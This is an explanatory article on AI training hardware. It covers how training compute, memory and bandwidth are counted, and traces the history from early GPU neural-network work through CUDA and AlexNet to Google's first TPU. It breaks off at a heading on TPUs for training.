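# Hardware for AI training since 2005, the growth of compute, and forecasts built on it

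## What a training run needs from a computer

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one number in the network influences another. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. To train a network, a developer starts with random parameter values and has a computer adjust them a little at a time, using a very large number of examples.

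In 2005 a researcher could train the neural networks of the time on an ordinary desktop computer. The largest training runs now take place in data centres full of specialised chips, and forecasters use the amount of arithmetic in these runs to estimate what future AI systems will be able to do. During training, a computer has to do arithmetic, store data and move it, and both the hardware and the forecasts are based on these tasks.

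### The training loop

Text for training a language model is split into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training repeats the same three steps on one batch of text after another.

In the forward pass, the computer feeds the tokens through the network layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how poor those probabilities were, given the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, the computer works from the loss back to the first layer and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the computer applies an optimiser, a rule that uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

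Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication. To compute each output of a layer, the computer multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the products. The weights form a matrix with one row per output, which multiplies the list of inputs. When the computer processes many tokens at once, their lists of inputs form a second matrix. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

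In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) profiled one layer of BERT-large, a Google language model, on an Nvidia V100. The V100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a highly parallel type of chip first made for drawing images. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went to normalising and element-by-element steps, which involve hardly any arithmetic but fetch and write back a lot of data. A count of arithmetic therefore gives the size of a training run quite accurately, but its duration somewhat less accurately.

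### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, written FLOP/s. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produced it.

For a language model there is a well-known shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from three matrix multiplications, each of which takes 2*n* FLOP per token in a layer with *n* weights. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one input, and the product is added to a running sum. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients. The gradients for the layer's inputs let the calculation continue into the layer below. The gradients for the weights take one multiplication per weight and one addition to accumulate the result over the batch. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown,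 Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, counts FLOP this way, and researchers still do. For example, *TESSERA v2* (2026), on models for Earth observation, gives the same derivation.

The shortcut leaves out part of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Part of attention multiplies intermediate results by each other without using any weights, so a count of weights misses it. Brown and colleagues put the omission at usually under 10% of the total for the models they compared. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count, which is 12% and 13% above the shortcut for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The gap widens with the length of text the model handles at once. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook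 *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, derives the ratio of the missing part to the rest as *T*/8*D*. Here *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *D* is the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. At a width of about 8,000, the missing part exceeds the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens. An error of a tenth is harmless for most estimates of training compute, because their inputs are themselves uncertain.

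In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The formula therefore counts only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so it needs as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model, although the chips must still store all 47 billion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters, activates 13 billion per token and processed 17 trillion tokens in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from existing text. The formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using all 400 billion parameters would overstate that figure about thirtyfold.

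The factor of 6 also assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates answers and the developer rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each answer, one by a reference model over the same answer, and an ordinary training pass. These take 2, 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, or about 10 in total.

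### What has to sit in memory

The precision of a number is how many bits the chip uses to store it. A 32-bit number takes four bytes and a 16-bit number takes two. Lower precision saves space and usually time, since the chip has less data to fetch and has circuits built for short numbers. A FLOP count is the same at any precision, but a chip's speed depends heavily on it, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless the precision is given.

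Mixed-precision training uses 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes and 32-bit numbers for the optimiser. A single update is often tiny compared with the weight it changes, and in the 16-bit format FP16 a change smaller than about one part in 4,000 disappears when the chip rounds the result. The optimiser therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, where small changes can accumulate.

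Adam, the optimiser OpenAI used for GPT-3, needs two more numbers per weight: a running average of recent gradients (the momentum) and a running average of their squares (the variance), which together set the size of each adjustment. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on memory-saving methods, calculates the total memory needed per parameter. The right-hand column below applies that figure to 175 billion parameters.

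| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | At 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 700 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The optimiser takes up three quarters of the total. A trained model that only has to answer questions needs only the memory in the first row and some working space, so a chip that runs a model comfortably may be far too small to train it. The 16 bytes apply only to Adam at these precisions, and other choices give other totals. Arcee, for instance, trained Trinity Large with a different optimiser, Muon.

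Training must also store the activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass. The backward pass needs them because the gradient of a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplied. Their size grows with the amount of text in the batch, so it can't be calculated from the number of parameters alone. For GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Rajbhandari and colleagues give 3 GB for the 16-bit weights, 24 GB for the full training state, and about 60 GB for the activations of 32 passages of roughly 1,000 tokens. For a network 64 layers deep and 8,192 wide, How To Scale Your Model calculates 84 terabytes of activations on a batch of 4 million tokens.

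Developers avoid most of this memory use by discarding activations and recalculating them when the backward pass reaches their layer. For GPT-2, this reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB. It requires a second forward pass, which raises the computation from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, an increase of a third.

### Bandwidth, interconnect and utilisation

Memory capacity and arithmetic speed are two hardware limits. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* adds a third, the rate at which data can move. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its own memory. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It must therefore do nearly 300 operations for each byte it moves, or part of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

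Unlike most other calculations, matrix multiplication can meet that demand. Multiplying two square matrices with *N* rows takes about 2*N*³ operations on 2*N*² numbers, so the work per number grows with the size of the matrices. Adding two lists of numbers takes one operation for every two numbers fetched, however long the lists are.

The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips and between machines. A model whose training state exceeds one chip's memory has to run on several chips, which must exchange activations and gradients throughout the run. The links are much slower than a chip's own memory. In one of the textbook's exercises, two TPU v5e chips (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) exchange data at 45 billion bytes per second, while each chip reads from its own memory at 820 billion bytes per second.

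Because of these delays, no real program reaches the speed on the specification sheet. The share that it does reach is its utilisation. Even in favourable conditions, the textbook puts the H100 at 80 to 85% of its claimed peak and TPUs at closer to 95%. Whole training runs, with their communication and data loading, do a good deal worse. The duration of a run follows from the achieved speed, as in EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from an open research group:

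time = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s that each chip achieves)

### GPT-3 as a worked example

Brown and colleagues list GPT-3 at 175.0 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The token count is the number the model processed, including repeats, since training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the filtered web text. The formula gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's table lists 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses the slightly more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

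At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's training state takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 of Nvidia's larger A100 chips, which have 80 GB each, before any activations are stored. This is a rule-of-thumb figure, and OpenAI probably needed a different amount. It trained on V100s, an earlier chip with less memory, and the GPT-3 paper credits one contributor with memory optimisations for "fully half-precision training", which suggests a smaller footprint per parameter.

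The best source for the training time is an estimate from Nvidia. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues measured how fast a model of GPT-3's size trained on 1,024 A100s and calculated that the full 300 billion tokens would take 34 days. At their batch size, that is about 95,000 weight updates, one every 31 seconds.

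Nvidia reports 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 45% of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. But its system recalculated activations, and the 45% counts the second forward pass as useful work, for a total of 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Without that pass the total is 6, and each chip delivered about 105 trillion FLOP/s, one third of peak. At full peak speed the same run would have taken 11 days. Published utilisation figures are comparable only when they count FLOP the same way, and often they don't. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a training system at ByteDance, reports 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs for a model of the same size, fast enough to process 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days. Its throughput figures imply about 6.2 FLOP per parameter per token, so its 55.2% should be compared with Nvidia's one third.

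A desktop processor in 2005 ran at around 3 billion cycles per second and could do a few operations in each, or roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. By the same formula, it would have needed 3.15 × 10¹³ seconds, or about a million years, to train GPT-3, even with perfect utilisation and unlimited memory. Nvidia estimates that a single V100 would take about 288 years.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Most discussion of training compute concerns how fast it grows, and writers switch freely between a yearly multiple and a doubling time. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year, the conversion is

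doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

Fivefold annual growth (*g* = 5) gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months. The annual growth factor for a given doubling time is *g* = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months), so a doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year. Researchers also measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold annual growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

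| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 24 months | 6.6 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year |

Doubling times make fast growth rates look more alike than they are. Doubling every 6 months means growing about fourfold a year, and doubling every 5.2 months means growing about fivefold. Over five years, these rates give growth of about 1,000 times and 3,100 times, so a small error in a fitted trend becomes a threefold error in a five-year projection.

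## Why neural networks moved to graphics processors, 2005 to 2012

Until about 2005, a researcher who wanted to train a neural network faster could wait for a faster computer. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary programs, had a higher clock speed in almost every new model, so existing programs ran faster without changes. Then clock speeds levelled off. Chip makers kept adding transistors, but a program could benefit only if it split its work into parts that ran at the same time. Matrix multiplication is easy to split this way, and the cheapest highly parallel chip on sale was the one in a PC's graphics card.

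### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip uses a little energy each time one switches. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it) multiplied by the square of the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. For a 30% reduction in both:

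- Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34.
- The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast.
- Power per transistor is energy times frequency, 0.34 × 1.43, or about 0.49.
- Each transistor takes up 0.7², or 0.49, of its old area.

When transistors shrink under Dennard scaling, the power and area of each one fall by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip can hold twice as many transistors, running 43% faster, and give off no more heat than before. This made each generation of chips faster for three decades.

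Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, and that became impossible. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch, and the insulating layer inside it had become so thin that current leaked through. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post, puts the two limits at about 1 volt and an insulator about 7 atoms thick. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks by 30%, the energy per switch falls by only 30%. At a clock 1.43 times as fast, each transistor then uses as much power as before, and since twice as many fit in the same area, the heat from that area doubles with every generation.

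According to *Dennard scaling*, an online text on chip technology, the trend began to fail with a notoriously hot version of Intel's Pentium 4 in 2004 and broke down around 2006. Researchers who compared GPUs with CPUs used a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in 2005, a 3.16 GHz chip with two cores (complete processors) in 2009, and a 3.2 GHz chip with four cores in 2010. Across these chips, clock speed rose 7% in five years, while the number of cores rose from one to four.

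### How a GPU differs from a CPU

Designers build CPUs to finish a single task as quickly as possible. Much of the chip therefore does no arithmetic. Some circuits predict which instructions will come next, others reorder instructions to avoid waiting, and large caches (fast on-chip memory) hold recently used data. These take up space and power, which limits the number of cores.

Graphics is a different problem. A GPU can calculate each pixel on a screen independently of the others, and a delay to one pixel doesn't matter as long as the whole picture is ready in time. GPU designers therefore spent their transistors on a large number of simple arithmetic units. When one group of calculations has to wait for data from memory, the GPU switches to another group. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), list the specifications of one chip of each kind:

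| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4 | 30 |
| Numbers a core handles at once | 4 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Peak speed, 32-bit | 102 billion FLOP/s | 311 to 933 billion FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 32 GB/s | 141 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 8 MB cache shared by all cores | 16 KB buffer in each core |
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |

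The GPU's higher peak assumes combined multiplications and additions, which not every program can use. Nvidia counts each arithmetic unit as a core, so it lists 240 cores for the GTX 280. The eight units in a group all carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. This design suits matrix multiplication, which repeats the same multiply-and-add millions of times, but it is poorly suited to programs that keep branching in different directions.

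### A neural network written as graphics

In 2005, programmers had to express neural network arithmetic as graphics rendering to run it on a GPU. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) describes how researchers at Microsoft Research and Stanford did this for handwriting recognition, where training took one to three weeks or more depending on the language. They were wary of specialized hardware because at least one of them had seen several projects with unusual chips fail. Such chips were expensive, poorly documented and out of date within a few years. High-end graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and manufacturers regularly released faster ones that still ran the old code.

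The programmable part of a graphics card was the pixel shader, a short program that the GPU ran once for each pixel to set its colour. A colour has four components, so each run produced four numbers. Steinkraus and colleagues stored each matrix as a rectangular image, with four values to a pixel, and had the GPU "draw" the result of each calculation as another image. This worked well for adding two matrices, but multiplying them was harder. Multiplication requires adding up a long row of products, and one pixel's shader could not pass anything to its neighbour's, so they calculated the products in one drawing pass and added them in several more. One training step used about twenty shaders.

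Steinkraus and colleagues considered other popular machine learning methods, including support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search, but rejected them because they needed too much memory access. Neural networks suited the GPU as long as the weights stayed on the card, because the AGP bus between CPU and GPU carried only 1 GB per second towards the card and much less in the other direction. The researchers therefore sent over only the training images, a thousand at a time.

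Their network had two layers of weights, the first connecting every input to each of *N* hidden units and the second connecting the hidden units to the outputs. During training, the GPU did about 3*N* multiply-adds for each input number sent over the bus. With too few hidden units, the GPU had to wait for data, and the network needed at least 300 before the bus was no longer the bottleneck.

The table shows training speeds on images of handwritten digits, as multiples of the speed of their own code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

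| Hidden units | Same CPU, Intel's maths library | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1× | 1.3× | 2.1× (unusable) |
| 600 | 2.2× | 2.3× | 5.9× (unusable) |
| 1,000 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 7.0× (unusable) |

The ATI card was the fastest, but a network trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. The card used 24-bit numbers, with only 16 bits for the digits, so rounding erased many small weight updates. Mixed-precision training avoids this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Running a trained network involves no weight updates, so 24 bits were enough, and the ATI card matched the CPU's accuracy at up to 3.4 times its speed.

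The GPU's best speedup falls from 3.3 times to 1.5 times in the table's second column, where the CPU used Intel's library. The library arranged the calculation to suit the Pentium's cache, which more than doubled the CPU's speed. Steinkraus and colleagues expected the gap to widen, since GPU speed had doubled in the latest generation and CPUs were improving more slowly.

### CUDA

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. It let programmers write GPU code in an extension of the C programming language, without having to express the computation in terms of triangles and pixels. The programmer writes an ordinary function, and the GPU runs it in thousands of threads, each working on its own piece of the data (Scherer and Behnke, 2009, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*). The threads are grouped into blocks of up to 512,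 and all the threads in a block run on the same multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for one of the 30 cores in the table above.

Threads in the same block can also exchange data through the core's 16 KB of fast memory, which pixel shaders could not do. A block can therefore add up a row of products without a series of drawing passes. Nvidia also supplied a library for matrix multiplication, so researchers could get good speed on the most important operation without writing the code themselves.

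Other programs still needed careful planning to run fast on a GPU, mostly to avoid fetching the same data twice. Scherer and Behnke trained convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Their filters covered 8 × 8 pixels and moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel fell under 16 positions of the filter. By applying eight filters at once and keeping only a narrow strip of the image in fast memory, they used each pixel 128 times each time they loaded it. The program's speed was then limited by the GPU's arithmetic rather than its memory.

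### Seventy times faster

The best-known early result with CUDA came from *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), in which Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford trained deep belief networks. These networks learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and the Stanford researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million.

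To show how copying data can waste a GPU, Raina and colleagues timed the multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. It took about 20 milliseconds, of which they attributed only 0.5% to arithmetic and the rest to moving the matrices on and off the card. That percentage must be too low. The multiplication takes about 2 billion FLOP, which even at its peak speed the card would have needed about 2 milliseconds to do, a tenth of the total. A GPU works separately from the CPU, so the timer may have stopped when the CPU sent its command, before the GPU had finished. Copying still took up most of the time. To limit it, Raina and colleagues kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

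They compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running Goto BLAS, the faster of two highly optimised matrix libraries they tried. The table gives the time to train one layer on a million examples.

| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13× |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16× |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68× |
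| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73× |

Raina and colleagues attributed the larger speedups to the GPU's greater efficiency with big matrices, but their timings suggest that the main cause was a slowdown on the CPU. From the 4.2-million-parameter model to the 45-million one, the number of parameters grew elevenfold and the GPU's time ninefold, so the GPU became only slightly more efficient. The CPU's time grew 42-fold, which means that for some reason it did about a quarter as much work per second on the largest model. If the CPU had kept up its earlier pace, the speedup on that model would have been about 19.

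The difference mattered less to a researcher with a deadline, since the CPU in the lab took 35 hours. A four-layer network with about 100 million parameters took around a day to train on the GPU and several weeks on the CPU. Other models gained less. Networks in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image ran about 10 times faster, because they involve many small matrices. Sparse coding, another method of learning from unlabelled data, ran 5 to 15 times faster.

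### Intel's reply

By 2010 researchers had published claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee and colleagues tested 14 routines from areas such as image processing, finance and physics simulation on one CPU and one GPU, with code optimised for each. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. Two routines ran faster on the CPU, and only one, which detects collisions between objects, ran more than ten times faster on the GPU. An earlier study had reported that a fluid simulation ran 114 times faster on a GPU. The gap shrank to 5 times when the CPU version used all four cores and arranged its data to suit the chip.

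Their explanation was that most studies compared carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, sometimes running on a weak CPU. Scherer and Behnke's reported speedups of 95 to 115 fit this description, since their CPU program used one thread on a four-core chip.

The paper met with suspicion because Intel sells CPUs. A blogger writing as mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, pointed out that the GTX 280 was two years old and the Core i7-960 was recent. The objection is fair, so 2.5 understates what a buyer could get from a GPU in mid-2010. Nvidia's Andy Keane, quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs* (2010), complained that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, though the paper names all 14. He also argued that developers found it hard to get good performance from multi-core CPUs, and the amount of tuning Intel had to do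 seems to support this. Lee and colleagues favoured the GPU in one respect by leaving out the time to copy data to the card, so they described their GPU results as an upper bound. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, drew attention to a Georgia Tech paper, *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, that cast similar doubt on the large claims.

For neural networks, the relevant figure is the speed of matrix multiplication. Both chips had well-tuned libraries for it, and the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s against the CPU's 94 billion, a factor of 3.9. That is much less than 70, but the card was cheap, anyone could add one to a PC, and GPUs were improving quickly. Three years later, researchers at Stanford measured 1,080 billion FLOP/s on a GTX 680, about three times as much as the GTX 280.

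### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve GPUs

One clear advantage of CPUs was that large companies already owned enormous numbers of them. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford used 1,000 machines, with 16,000 CPU cores in total, to train a network with over a billion parameters in a few days. The network learned from unlabelled images, and some of its units came to respond to particular objects, such as human faces.

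Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware that a university could buy. Three machines, each with four GTX 680 cards, trained a network of more than a billion parameters in a couple of days. The researchers used 10 million thumbnails from YouTube videos and, like Le, found a unit that could tell faces from other images. Its accuracy was 88%, compared with 65% for guessing.

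Coates and colleagues put each GPU at about 1 trillion FLOP/s, or 12 trillion for all twelve. Le's 16,000 CPU cores, at a modest 5 billion FLOP/s each, would have come to 80 trillion. By these figures, one GPU had the capacity of about 200 cores, not more than a thousand. Unless Le's run involved far more training, most of the cores' capacity went unused, most likely because of the time spent on communication. Coates and colleagues calculated that a GPU could work out the gradients of a 250-million-parameter network in milliseconds per image, while copying them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds. They bought a much faster type of network, InfiniBand, and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so that it mostly needed data already on its own card.

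Researchers could now train far larger networks than they knew how to use. A network of 11 billion parameters took about three days to train on 16 machines, but its best face detector was 86.5% accurate, slightly worse than a smaller network's, and its detectors for cats and human bodies were also worse.

### AlexNet

The result that made GPUs standard in machine learning came from AlexNet, a smaller network trained on only two cards. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle, from 1.2 million labelled examples in ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had been building since 2007.

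Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Training the network took more than the 3 GB of memory on one card. The weights, gradients and momentum for its 60 million parameters took up only about 0.7 GB at 32 bits. Most of the rest went to activations, because Krizhevsky trained on 128 images at a time. He put half of the network on each card, using about 2 GB per card, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers.

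Training took five to six days, for 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. Processing one image takes about 1.43 billion FLOP for the forward pass, or about 4.3 billion with the backward pass. The total is therefore about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the usual starting point for charts of how training compute has grown. Over five and a half days, the two cards averaged just under 1 trillion FLOP/s, or about 31% of their combined peak. A 2005 desktop running at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would have taken about a year and a half.

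AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet competition on 30 September 2012 and won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among its five best guesses. The runner-up's error was more than 10 percentage points higher. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million ImageNet photographs, so it took several times as much computation as a single AlexNet.

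Convolutional networks had run on GPUs and won contests before AlexNet. A team led by Dan Cireşan at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA reported a 60-fold speedup from GPUs in 2011, and its networks won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. But ImageNet was much larger than the datasets in most earlier contests, and AlexNet won by a wide enough margin to draw researchers' attention. Before 2012, most computer vision researchers wrote their own rules for picking out edges, corners and textures. Within a few years, most of them were training neural networks on GPUs. These were still chips for drawing images, as chips designed for neural networks came later. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton expected faster GPUs and larger datasets to improve their results without any change to the method.

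## Chips redesigned for matrix multiplication

AlexNet ran on chips designed for video games. In 2015 Google began running neural networks in its data centres on the first TPU, a chip that did little except multiply matrices. Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, and Amazon and others later built their own chips. Over the same period, designers moved to number formats with fewer and fewer bits, which accounts for much of the growth in advertised speed.

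### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that could use it ran almost free on spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the change of mind to a 2013 forecast. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech recognition networks would need so much computation that Google would have to double its data centres. Doing that with CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google set out to build a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The chip was only for inference (running a trained model), and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months.

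The main part of the chip was a grid of 256 × 256 cells, and each cell multiplied two 8-bit whole numbers and added the product to a running sum. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell per cycle and 700 million cycles per second, the peak was 92 trillion operations per second. A trained network usually works well enough with 8-bit whole numbers, which need much smaller circuits than 16-bit floating-point numbers do. An 8-bit multiplier can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, and an 8-bit adder can take a thirteenth of the energy and one thirty-eighth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point adder.

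Jouppi and colleagues designed the TPU without the caches, branch prediction and instruction reordering of a CPU. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip. The TPU had about a dozen types of instruction, which it received from the server it was plugged into instead of fetching them itself.

### A systolic array, step by step

Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the TPU's designers wanted to use each number many times per read. They chose a systolic array, a design from the late 1970s in which numbers pass from cell to cell in a regular rhythm. According to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), the TPU was the first commercially successful processor built this way.

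In the TPU's version, each cell holds one weight. On every clock cycle the cell takes an input from its left and a running sum from above, multiplies the input by its weight, and adds the product to the sum. It then passes the input to the right and the new sum down. Each row of cells handles one input of the layer, and each column produces one output.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has to process two examples, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top cells hold the weights 1 and 2, and the bottom cells hold 3 and 4. The first input of each example enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the sum from the row above arrives.

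| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = 31 | 6 × 4 + 10 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 8 × 4 + 14 = 46 |

The finished sums, (23, 34) for the first example and (31, 46) for the second, leave from the bottom row and match the ordinary matrix product. The array did eight multiplications but read only four inputs from memory, and it never wrote a partial sum back. In the TPU's full grid, each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications. Once the grid is full, it produces 256 finished sums per cycle.

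### Speed and energy against the chips of 2015

Jouppi and colleagues ran six Google programs, which represented 95% of the company's neural network inference, on the TPU and on two other chips from its data centres. The table shows one of the two GPUs on the Nvidia K80 card.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 (one GPU) | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1.3 trillion, 32-bit | 2.8 trillion, 32-bit | 92 trillion, 8-bit |
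| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Average speed, each program counted equally | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average speed, weighted by use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

Individual networks varied widely around the averages. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while one language network ran only 1.2 times as fast, no faster than on the GPU.

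Part of the TPU's advantage came from limits on response time. Many of the programs served people waiting for an answer, and for one of them the developers required a response within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. GPUs get their speed from large batches, which take longer to finish. Under that limit, the K80 reached 37% of its best throughput on that program and the TPU reached 80%. The choice of GPU and its settings also helped the TPU. Google ran the K80 without its faster clock setting, to avoid extra power and cooling, and excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because their memory lacked error protection.

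According to the paper's abstract, the TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPU and the GPU, but this range excludes the power of the server that each accelerator needs. With the server included, the TPU's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times the CPU's and 14 to 16 times the GPU's. The TPU also saved little power at low load, drawing 88% of its full power when it ran an image network at a tenth of full load.

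### Most of Google's programs waited for memory

Four of the six programs made up about 90% of TPU use in July 2016, and they ran far below peak speed. Their weights did not fit on the chip, so the TPU had to read them from separate memory at only 34 GB/s. At that rate, a program had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds with each byte of weights to keep the grid busy.

In a layer where every input connects to every output, the computer uses each one-byte weight once per example, so the number of multiply-adds per byte equals the batch size. Google's most important program of this type used batches of 200, which limited it to at most 200 ÷ 1,350, or 15%, of the peak. That is about 14 trillion operations per second, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. A batch of 250 would have taken 10 milliseconds and missed the deadline. Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions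 in an image, so one of them did 2,888 multiply-adds per byte and reached 86 trillion operations per second.

In a model of the TPU's performance, four times the memory bandwidth made the programs three times as fast on average, while four times the clock speed made almost no difference to the four programs limited by how fast they could load weights. A grid of 512 × 512 cells was slightly slower than the original, because a matrix that doesn't fit the grid exactly leaves cells empty. With the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have run 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast, but it would have needed about 10% more chip area and 40 more watts per server. Jouppi and colleagues say this might have been possible if they had had more than 15 months to design the chip.

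### TPUs for training, and Nvidia's Tensor Cores

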